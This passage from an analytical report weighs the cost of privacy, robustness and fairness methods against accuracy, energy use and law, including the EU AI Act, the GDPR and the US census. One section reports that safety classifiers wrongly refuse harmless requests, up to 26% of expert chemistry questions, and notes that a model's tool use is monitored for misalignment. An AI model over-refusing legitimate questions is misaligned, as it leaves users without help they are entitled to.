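The extra errors of a less accurate model accumulate for as long as it is in use. In the ImageNet experiment by De and colleagues, private fine-tuning at ε = 8 lowered accuracy by 1.8 percentage points, or 18,000 more wrong answers per million queries. If training costs $10,000 without privacy and $35,000 with it, and each wrong answer costs the operator 10 cents, the extra errors will have cost more than the extra training after about 14 million queries.

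The best private model for a fixed training budget is usually smaller than the best ordinary one, so it needs less computation per query. Robustness often requires a larger network, and doubling the number of parameters about doubles the computation per query.

The overhead recurs each time the developer retrains the model on changed data. Private retraining also weakens the privacy guarantee. If a person's record stays in the data for 12 monthly runs at ε = 1 each, its guarantee can weaken to ε = 12 over the year. To keep the yearly total at 1, the developer has to add more noise to each run or retrain less often.

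For fairness, separate thresholds add only one comparison per query.

### Lifetime overhead

A language model with N parameters takes about 6N operations per token in training and 2N per token in use. If the developer trains it on D tokens and it later processes T tokens for users, the total is 6ND + 2NT. Let f be the overhead factor for training and q the overhead factor for a query. Protection then multiplies lifetime computation by

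(6ND · f + 2NT · q) / (6ND + 2NT) = (3f + r · q) / (3 + r)

where r = T/D, the number of tokens served per training token. For DP-SGD and adversarial training with an unchanged model size, q is 1. If f is 3.5 and the model serves ten times its training tokens, the result is 20.5/13, or 1.58. At a hundred times, it is 110.5/103, or 1.07. The same formula works for image models if D and T count images.

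| Training overhead factor | r = 1 | r = 10 | r = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (private training with fast software) | 1.38 | 1.12 | 1.01 |
| 3.5 (private training with default Opacus) | 2.88 | 1.58 | 1.07 |
| 9 (TRADES with ten attack steps) | 7.00 | 2.85 | 1.23 |
| 26 (VaultGemma's training tokens compared with Gemma 3 1B's) | 19.75 | 6.77 | 1.73 |

Heavy use makes the training overhead a smaller share of lifetime computation, but it doesn't reduce any extra computation per query. If a robust network needs twice as many parameters, q is 2 and the training factor rises from 9 to 18. At r = 100, its lifetime computation is then 2.5 times that of the ordinary model, and this ratio stays above 2 however much people use the model.

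The formula leaves out experiments and tuning, which can take more computation than the final training run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimated that final runs made up 9.6% of research and development compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. If all development takes 10 times as much computation as the final run, and privacy slows all of it by a factor of 3.5, the model has to serve 100 times as many tokens as it was trained on, rather than 10 times, before the lifetime factor falls to 1.58. The real effect should be smaller, because experiments on public data don't need private training.

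Fine-tuning for individual customers adds more training. If a company fine-tunes a model for 1,000 customers, each time on 0.01% as many tokens as in the original training, these runs together take 10% as much computation as the original training. If only the fine-tuning is private, and privacy multiplies its computation by 3.5, lifetime computation at r = 10 rises by about 6%. Bahi, Ourici and Gasmi (2026), in *Environmental Impact of Generative and Agentic AI*, also warn that many such fine-tuned models could together use substantial energy, but they made no measurements.

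The number of operations is also an imperfect measure of energy use. Chips usually run at a lower share of their top speed when they generate text than when they train, so each operation tends to take more energy during generation. The training overhead is therefore a smaller part of lifetime energy than the formula gives.

### Training's share of energy use

If training accounts for a share s of an ordinary model's lifetime energy, a method that multiplies training energy by f multiplies lifetime energy by 1 + s(f − 1), provided that queries use the same energy as before.

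Most recent estimates attribute more energy to using AI models than to training them. *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026) cites an estimate that use accounts for 80% to 90% of all AI computing power. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026) attributes the vast majority of AI's energy footprint to use. OpenAI, however, split its 2025 compute about evenly between serving users and research, including training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

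For AI video generation, *Measured from the feed* (2026) estimates that halving the number of retraining runs would lower 2026 emissions by 16.6%, which implies that retraining causes about a third of them. For AI weather forecasting, by contrast, *Energy-Aware Earth System Science* (2026) estimates that training takes more than 99% of the energy used by a system that makes four forecasts a day for a year. At that rate, training would still account for over 90% after ten years.

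| Case | Share of training | Lifetime factor if training takes 3.5 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| AI industry, counting everything except use as training | 10% to 20% | 1.25 to 1.5 |
| AI video generation | About 33% | 1.8 |
| OpenAI in 2025, counting all research as training | About 50% | 2.25 |
| AI weather forecasting, one year | Over 99% | 3.5 |

These factors are only illustrative, because the shares come from ordinary training and mix measures of computing power, emissions and energy. The OpenAI figure is also an upper estimate. If privacy protection slowed only the final training runs, and these again made up about a tenth of research spending, the factor would be about 1.1. The training overhead could matter more for a hospital model that reads a few dozen scans a day, which may resemble the weather systems more than a popular chatbot.

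Training's share of energy use may change quickly. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, which would raise training's share if nothing else changed. But video generation and AI agents can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per query as simple text generation.

### Randomized smoothing

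Adversarial training can't rule out that a better attack exists. Randomized smoothing can prove, for a given input, that no small change will alter the answer, but it has to run the model many times. The program makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common class. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that this answer stays the same for every change to the image with a total size below

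R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

The total size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in color values, which run from 0 to 1. σ is the noise level, and p is a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy is assigned the winning class. Φ⁻¹ converts that probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and p = 99%, R is about 1.16. A change of total size 1 is enough to alter 1,000 pixels by 8 on a 0–255 scale.

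The program must estimate p from a sample, and R is large only if p is very close to 1. Even if all n copies get the same class, the program can conclude with 99.9% confidence only that p is at least 0.001^(1/n). The largest R it can prove is therefore 1.5σ with 100 copies, 2.5σ with 1,000, 3.2σ with 10,000 and 3.8σ with 100,000.

Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies to choose the class and 100,000 more to estimate p. Certifying one image this way takes as much computation as training the same network on about 33,000 images, or two-thirds of an epoch on CIFAR-10. The table shows their certification time on an RTX 2080 Ti. The other times come from *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026), which also used 100,000 copies.

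| Chip | Network and images | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti | ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 15 s |
| Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti | ResNet-50, ImageNet | 110 s |
| Nvidia A100 | ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 9.8 s |
| Nvidia A100 | Vision transformer, ImageNet | 123.5 s |
| Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano (small device) | ResNet-110, CIFAR-10 | 91.8 s |
| Raspberry Pi 4 | SqueezeNet, CIFAR-10 | 690.9 s |

A data center can shorten the delay by dividing the copies among many GPUs, although the total computation stays the same. A robot with a single small chip can't do this, and an answer that takes a minute and a half comes too late to help it avoid an obstacle.

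An operator who needs only the smoothed answer, without a certificate, can use far fewer copies. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues got an answer for an ImageNet picture in 0.15 seconds. The program returned no answer for 12% of the pictures because the vote was too close, compared with 4% for 1,000 copies and 1% for 10,000. An attacker may also be able to force it to return no answer. Using 100 copies still takes 100 times the computation of an ordinary query, so if training takes the ordinary amount of computation and r = 10, lifetime computation would be 77 times as high.

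Training for smoothing takes comparatively little compute because it adds random noise to the training images instead of running attack steps. But more noise lowers clean accuracy, which on ImageNet was 67% at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1.

### Faster certificates

Part of the computation for smoothing depends on how it is implemented. In tests by Lin and colleagues, a method with better statistical bounds cut the time per CIFAR-10 image from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds, with almost the same certified accuracy (the share of images that the model classifies correctly and the program can certify). *RRISE* (2026) describes other methods that use fewer noisy copies for easy inputs, but notes that they still have to run the model on noisy copies of every input.

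Lin and colleagues propose a method that saves more time. It runs the network once and approximates how noise would change the outputs. This cut the time to 0.7 seconds on an A100 and from 690.9 to 1.4 seconds on a Raspberry Pi. But the approximation treats part of the network as linear near the input, and the certificate doesn't account for the resulting error.

The paper's results suggest that this error is large. For a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise, ordinary smoothing had only 8.4% certified accuracy at a radius of zero, because the network did badly on real noisy images. The reported figure for the new method was 85.4%. The new method therefore probably doesn't certify the same smoothed classifier, and its speedup doesn't show that the original guarantee now takes little compute.

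*Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) explicitly accepts a weaker guarantee to save computation. Without training a new model, the method tunes a low-compute test on unlabeled examples to limit false approvals, in which the test accepts an input although an attack has changed the model's prediction. On average, false approvals make up at most 5% of all future inputs, but they may be concentrated in one class or group.

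| Method, ImageNet | Runs of the model per image | Images certified |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary smoothing | 2,000 | 70.1% |
| Cheap test alone | 51 | 56.1% |
| Cheap test, then smoothing if it rejects the image | 829 on average | 72.4% |

Of the 51 runs, 50 are for choosing the class and only one is for the test. In the combined version, images that fail the test still need the full procedure, so the longest delay hardly changes.

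Not every robustness guarantee adds overhead to each query. Zargarbashi and colleagues also cite a method that certifies an image in a single run by analyzing the network itself. Its certified accuracy was 35.0%, compared with 56.1% for smoothing on a different network. Such methods also need access to the network's parameters and often must be adapted to each new design, whereas smoothing works with any classifier.

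### Private prediction

Instead of using DP-SGD, a company can train a model without privacy and add randomness to its answers, which is called private prediction. Each answer then uses up part of the privacy budget. DP-SGD uses the budget during training, so the finished model can answer any number of queries without further privacy loss. Its guarantee also holds if an attacker obtains the parameters, while private prediction protects the data only if the parameters stay secret.

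van der Maaten (2020), in *The Trade-Offs of Private Prediction*, tested a method that divides the training data into 256 parts and trains a model on each. Training takes about as much computation as for one model on all the data, but every query has to run all 256 models. They vote, and the program picks a class with probability proportional to

e^(ε · votes / B)

where B is the number of queries the system must be able to answer. Suppose there are ten classes, ε is 1 and all 256 models agree. The program returns their answer almost every time if B is 10, but only 59% of the time if B is 100 and 13% if B is 1,000. Picking at random would return it 10% of the time.

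In tests with simple models on MNIST at ε = 1 and δ = 0, this method was more accurate than private training only up to about 80 queries. With δ = 10⁻⁵, DP-SGD was at least as accurate for any number of queries. Private prediction therefore suits small, fixed tasks better than public services. PATE's labeling step is one such task, because it labels a limited set of examples.

Language models would use up the budget especially fast because they generate one token at a time. *Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (2024) counts each token as a prediction, so a budget of 1,000 predictions would cover only ten 100-token answers.

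In theory, a larger training set can remove the limit on queries. According to *Private Truly-Everlasting Robust-Prediction* (2024), earlier methods could answer m queries with about V · √m training examples, where V measures the complexity of the set of possible models. Answering a hundred times as many queries therefore requires ten times as much data. A newer method answers unlimited queries with about V²/(αε²) examples, where α sets the desired accuracy. For V = 100, α = 0.1 and ε = 1, that is about 100,000 examples, ignoring constants and other factors. This result doesn't show that the method is practical for large networks.

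### Filters around language models

Developers often protect a language model with separate classifiers that check requests and answers for harmful content. These classifiers add computation to every query, and developers test their reliability rather than prove it mathematically.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of these classifiers increased compute by 23.7% and refusals of harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points. The newer version adds about 1% to compute and wrongly refuses 0.05% of harmless requests. It saves compute by screening all traffic with a lightweight check that reuses the model's internal activations, and running a stronger classifier only on the exchanges the check flags.

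A filter that adds 23.7% to inference computation will have added more computation than a training overhead factor of 3.5 once the model has served about 32 times as many tokens as it was trained on. If the filter adds only 1%, this takes about 750 times as many.

Both figures come from the developer, and the 1% applies to traffic on a large model, Claude Opus 4.0. The same stronger classifier would add a larger percentage to a smaller model. Other kinds of monitoring may also take more computation. According to *Exstill* (2026), OpenAI checks all tool use by its Astra model for signs of misalignment and describes the computation this takes as significant.

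Some users can face far more refusals than the average rate suggests. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) found that the earlier filter wrongly flagged 1.5% of questions from a general chemistry test but 26% of those from an expert-level one. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes, so a developer can reduce wrong refusals by using more computation on each query.

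## How should the costs bear on laws that require trustworthy AI?

European law requires some AI developers to protect personal data, secure their systems against attacks and check for bias, but it lets them choose the training method. None of the main legal texts requires differential privacy or adversarial training by name. The cost of these methods matters because the law usually requires "appropriate" measures, and a company may argue that an expensive method is not appropriate.

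### The legal texts

The EU AI Act of 2024 sets detailed duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants or form part of a medical device. Article 10 requires providers of these systems to examine their data for biases that could harm people's health or rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against them. It does not specify a fairness criterion, so providers still have to choose one, such as equal error rates or calibration.

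*Article 15*, as published on the European Commission's page, requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against adversarial examples, tampering with the training data and attacks on confidentiality. The provider must also declare the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. Adversarial training is one way to meet these duties, but a provider may use other defenses instead.

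Providers don't have to meet these duties yet. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to the products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The original dates were August 2026 and August 2027. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, explains that late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities had made compliance harder than expected.

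Under the amendment, a system that meets the conditions of the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of digital products, now counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. The amendment also widened an exception that lets companies use sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias. The exception used to cover only providers of high-risk systems, but now also covers companies that use such systems and developers of other AI. A company that sets a separate threshold for each group may need this exception, because it has to know who belongs to which group.

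The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already applies to training on personal data. Article 25 requires companies to build data protection into their systems, and Article 32 requires them to keep the data secure. Under both articles, companies must take into account the state of the art, the cost of implementation and the risks to people. Both mention pseudonymization (replacing names with codes) as a possible measure, but neither mentions differential privacy.

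In Opinion 28/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, explained when a trained model counts as anonymous. The chance of extracting personal data from the model, or obtaining it through queries, must be insignificant given all the means someone is reasonably likely to use. The Board mentions differential privacy as one technique that can help but sets no value for ε. The GDPR doesn't apply to an anonymous model, so developers have a reason to use strong protection. A model that isn't anonymous can still be legal if the company has a valid legal basis for using the data.

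In the United States, voluntary NIST guidelines by Near, Darais and colleagues (SP 800-226) explain how to judge a claim of differential privacy. They advise checking ε together with what counts as a record, whether the program is correct and how well the company protects the original data. For example, a small ε doesn't help people whose records leak from an unsecured server.

### Cost as a defense

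A company could argue that private training is too expensive to count as an appropriate measure. The GDPR leaves some room for this argument because it lists cost as a factor to consider. But the European Data Protection Board's 2020 guidelines on Article 25 allow a company to choose a cheaper measure only if it is also effective, and a company must comply even if it can't afford to.

Article 15 of the AI Act doesn't mention cost, so an argument based on cost would depend on the word "appropriate". *Risk, reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* discusses this word in relation to the safety regulation principle that risks should be as low as reasonably practicable. In British law, this means a company must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk. European courts have not yet decided whether a similar test applies to Article 15.

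The usual reply to the cost argument is that much of the overhead comes from the software implementation. Kandakatla makes this point about the factor of 3.55 measured with default Opacus, and the results with faster software support it. If ordinary training costs $10,000, a factor of about 3.5 raises the bill to about $35,000. The factors of 2.0 to 2.4 that McKenna and colleagues measured for image networks with JAX-Privacy would raise it to only $20,000–$24,000. A company that relies on the higher figure should have to explain why it couldn't use faster software.

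A small company may be unable to avoid an overhead this year even if the rest of the industry can. Rewriting a PyTorch program in JAX, for example, may take it several weeks, which could cost more than the $11,000 to $15,000 saved on one training run. Regulators should therefore ask which reliable tools the company could have used, not which published result was the fastest.

The reply fails when the main cost is lost accuracy on a small dataset. For convex losses, the formulas given earlier imply that privacy adds more error than limited data does when

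n < p/ε²

where p is the number of parameters and n the number of examples. For a hospital with 2,000 patients that trains a model with 10,000 parameters at ε = 1, the error due to privacy is about 0.05 and the error due to limited data about 0.022, leaving out constants. At ε = 8, the error due to privacy falls to 0.006, but the guarantee is much weaker.

This formula doesn't cover neural networks, although their accuracy also falls when data are scarce. Faster chips can't give the hospital data from more patients with a rare disease, and a wrong diagnosis harms patients too. The hospital therefore has a good case for not using DP-SGD at ε = 1. It could start from a model pretrained on public data, accept a larger ε or let only its own doctors use the model.

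A company that uses lost accuracy as a defense should first have to show that it tuned its private training run well. Most of the loss that Kandakatla measured on CIFAR-10 was avoidable, so a company could exaggerate its own loss by tuning badly. The company should also report accuracy for each group, because the loss often differs between groups.

### Requiring a method

Lawmakers could require differential privacy for models trained on sensitive data. The best argument for this is that the guarantee covers attacks nobody has thought of yet. Private training can also take less computation than thorough testing. To measure how much a model reveals about its training data, testers often train many comparison models, some with a certain record and some without. A test with 64 comparison models takes 64 ordinary training runs, while private training takes the equivalent of 1 to 3.5 runs for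 most models with reasonable software.

A developer could easily satisfy a rule that requires only "differential privacy" without protecting anyone. For example, at ε = 50, one record may change the probability of a result by a factor of 5 × 10²¹. The rule would have to set limits for ε and δ and define a record, but any single limit would be too strict for some small hospitals and too loose for some large companies.

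Developers could satisfy a rule that requires adversarial training by training with a single-step attack, even if the model then failed against projected gradient descent (PGD), a multi-step attack. A more specific rule, such as one that requires ten PGD steps, would prevent developers from switching to faster methods that are just as robust.

Laws that require particular methods also burden small companies more. Correlated noise, for example, can triple training time on a modest server but hardly slow it at a company whose machines have plenty of memory.

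Regulators would also need to check that companies use the method. Adding less noise than promised makes a model more accurate, so a company has a reason to cheat. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* cites a report that one component of Apple's differential privacy system uploaded data with its protection turned off. Hardware-backed proof could help, but most older GPUs don't support it on their own.

A safe harbor would keep most of the benefits. A company that trains with differential privacy within published limits would count as having protected its training data against leaks from the model. Other companies could use different methods but would have to show that those methods work.

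### Requiring a tested result

A law could instead require a result, such as a minimum accuracy under attack, and let developers choose how to reach it. Developers could switch to a faster method as soon as one appears, so the law wouldn't depend on any overhead figure.

This works fairly well for robustness. Running a 20-step attack with ten random starts on 10,000 images takes about 27% as much computation as ordinary training on 50,000 images for 100 epochs, using the earlier count for attack steps. A small company can probably afford that, and a public laboratory could run the test for several companies.

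A robustness test is only as reliable as the attack it uses, because a model whose robustness collapsed during single-step training can still pass a single-step test. Regulators would need to choose strong attacks, update them and let testers design new ones for each model. The test should also fit the system's use, so a test for a model that reads road signs should include signs with stickers on them.

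For privacy, a test can disprove a claim but can't confirm it. If an attack correctly flags a share TPR of the people in the training data and wrongly flags a share FPR of those outside it, the definition of differential privacy implies

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ) / FPR)

If an attack correctly identifies 50% of the people in the data and wrongly flags 1% of the others, ε is at least 3.9, assuming δ is negligible, so a claim of ε = 1 is false. If the attack fails, ε may still be large, because a better attack might succeed.

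### Requiring disclosure

Disclosure costs the least, because developers already have most of the information. It would also help buyers compare products. Article 15 already requires providers to declare accuracy, and lawmakers or standards bodies could add the following:

| Subject | Information to disclose |
|---|---|
| Privacy | ε, δ, what counts as a record, how the program draws batches, which training data the guarantee leaves out |
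| Robustness | Allowed changes to the input, attacks tested, clean and robust accuracy |
| Fairness | Criterion, population tested, error rates for each group |
| Energy | Energy for the final run, for tuning and per query, with the chip and the method of measurement |

These reports would stay useful longer than a fixed rule because each one lists the date, hardware and software for its figures. Regulators could use them to see how the overhead changes.

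Disclosure doesn't stop a company from selling a model with ε = 50, and few buyers would know what that number means. A company could also report a figure that Gomez and colleagues computed, which buyers would understand more easily. It is the highest share of people in the training data that an attack could identify at a given rate of false alarms.

The extra paperwork would still take a small company relatively more time, though standard software could fill in much of the table automatically. The European Parliament and Council have already allowed small and medium-sized companies to use a simplified form for technical documentation. Their regulation also lets smaller providers use simpler quality management, but it doesn't lower the level of protection they must achieve.

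### Leaving it to liability

Lawmakers could also let companies decide for themselves and make them pay for any harm. A company usually knows its own costs better than a regulator does. A court can examine whether a nominal guarantee gives real protection and consider which software was available when the company trained the model.

Liability works best when the harm is visible, as in a crash caused by a manipulated road sign. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to software, including AI, placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury and property damage, but not a privacy violation or discrimination alone. The GDPR allows people to claim compensation for privacy violations.

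However, few people will find out that a model revealed their data, and proving it is even harder. Suppose a model causes €1 million of harm, but victims recover only 5% of this. The company expects to pay €50,000, so it has no financial reason to spend €100,000 on protection that would prevent all the harm. A small company may also go bankrupt before it pays.

A combination would avoid the worst of these problems. Providers of high-risk systems would disclose the figures in the table, and regulators would set the required test results for robustness and fairness. Providers that use differential privacy would get a safe harbor, and liability would cover harm that the tests miss.

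### Differential privacy in the US census

The dispute over the US census shows how the choice of privacy method influences who is affected by the loss of accuracy. The census produces tables rather than a trained model, and adding noise to a table takes almost no computation, so the main drawback is lost accuracy.

US law forbids the Census Bureau from publishing data that identify a person or business. For the 2020 Census, the Bureau added differentially private noise to most of its tables, but not to the state totals that determine seats in the House of Representatives. The noise reduces accuracy most for small places, because an error of five people is 5% of a village of 100 but only 0.005% of a city of 100,000. People in small places are also the easiest to identify, so they had the most to gain from the protection, even though their data lost the most accuracy.

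The formal guarantee was weak too. For the population tables used to draw voting districts, the Bureau set ε at 17.14, well above the limit of 10 that Ponomareva and colleagues call reasonable. According to the Tax Policy Center's *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, the Bureau could in return measure the risk of disclosure, publish more detailed tables and report the effect on data quality more openly than in earlier censuses.

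In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce banned the method. Its *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) forbids the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis from adding random noise to any statistical product. They must instead make the figures less detailed, for example by rounding or combining groups, and may withhold figures only as a last resort. The ban also covers older methods, such as swapping records between places, which the Census Bureau had used since 1990.

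The Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026) defends the order by saying that noise had raised concerns about accuracy and trust. It also acknowledges that the permitted methods can reduce the amount and detail of data, especially for small areas and groups.

Dwork (2026), in *An American privacy emergency*, argues that the order will make the statistics less useful, less private or both. Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, describes a county with two towns, each with one brewery and one bottling company. Here is a version of that example with invented numbers of employees:

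| | Brewery | Bottling company | Published total |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Bend | 12 | 5 | 17 |
| South Bend | 20 | 8 | 28 |
| Published total | 32 | 13 | |

Suppose the Bureau also publishes a total of 20 employees for the two publicly owned businesses, the North Bend brewery and the South Bend bottling company. Although every published figure combines two businesses, adding 17 and 20, subtracting 13 and halving the result shows that the North Bend brewery has 12 employees. To prevent this, the Bureau would have to withhold a total or round the figures, and someone planning to open a brewery would know less about the market.

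In *Explaining Department Administrative Order "Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products"* (2026), APDU, an association of people who use public data, expects rural and tribal areas to lose the most data. In Kansas, 33 counties have fewer than 4,000 people. Local officials could apply to see the confidential data in a secure research facility, but many rural communities have no such facility nearby and can't afford the staff. APDU says even critics of the 2020 method oppose the ban.

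The order applies only to new products, so the published 2020 results stay as they are. In August 2026, the Bureau announced an indefinite delay of the 2025 one-year results of the American Community Survey, its large yearly survey of households. The Census Project (2026), a coalition of more than 800 organizations, blamed the order and asked the government to resolve the problem. *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality* (Hart, 2026) reports that the Bureau's leaders say they are not discontinuing any product. The Bureau plans to publish trial tables for the 2030 Census in mid-2027 and to finish changing its methods for the yearly survey by 2029.

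A lawsuit against the 2020 method is also before the Supreme Court. According to Loyola Law School's *Univ. of S. Florida College Republicans v. Lutnick*, the plaintiffs challenged both differential privacy and the Bureau's estimates of missing residents in group housing. A federal court dismissed the case in February 2026 because they had sued too late, and dismissed a new complaint in July because they lacked standing. In its *Motion of the Federal Appellees to Affirm*, the Department of Justice asks the Supreme Court to uphold the dismissal. The motion presents only two questions, whether the plaintiffs have standing to challenge the group housing estimates and whether they sued in time, so the Court may never rule on differential privacy.

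Desfontaines argues in *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products* that banning a tool doesn't remove the underlying trade-off. Small places got detailed but noisy figures under the 2020 method, and may get no separate figures under the order. The order also prevents the Bureau from choosing the best method for each product. A law that required differential privacy for every AI model would likewise prevent developers from choosing the best method for each model.

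### Benchmarks and public funding

Hardware benchmarks could give regulators better evidence about costs. MLPerf, the best-known set, measures how long a machine takes to train a standard model to a target quality, but it covers only ordinary training. Kandakatla proposes adding a "Trust" track for private and robust training.

Such a track should follow the rules for sound measurement described earlier, including matching guarantees and attacks the entrants did not train against. It should also set a target accuracy, require an ordinary run on the same machine and include at least one test on a cheap GPU.

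The GDPR already requires companies to consider the state of the art, and the benchmark's results would give courts and regulators a measure of it at a known date. Chip makers might tune their software only for the benchmark's models, so the organizers would have to change the models periodically.

Public funding for software could also save money, because many companies can use the same program. If better software cut the overhead factor from 3.5 to 1.5 for 1,000 companies that each spend $10,000 on an ordinary run, they would save $20 million in total. Google and Meta already support private training libraries, so public money would do more good in areas they neglect, such as independent checks of the privacy code, support for unusual models and help for small companies switching libraries.

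Better software doesn't restore the accuracy lost on small datasets. To recover it, governments could help hospitals train models together on data from more patients, or fund models pretrained on medical images that patients have agreed to share.

### Conflicts with energy rules

The AI Act calls for standards bodies to work on reducing the energy use of high-risk systems, and it requires developers of general-purpose models to document energy use. Neither rule limits energy use. A later cap on training energy would discourage robust training, which can take nine times as much computation as ordinary training.

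Rules based on computation have a similar effect. As adopted in 2024, the AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A model that needs 2 × 10²⁴ operations with ordinary training would need 1.8 × 10²⁵ if adversarial training multiplied the total by nine. If regulators counted the steps used to generate attacks during training, the developer would face additional duties because it made the model more robust.

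A cap on training energy could increase total energy use, because developers might switch from adversarial training to randomized smoothing, which can take far more computation over a model's lifetime. Regulators should therefore set energy targets for a model's whole lifetime and compare only models with the same guarantee.
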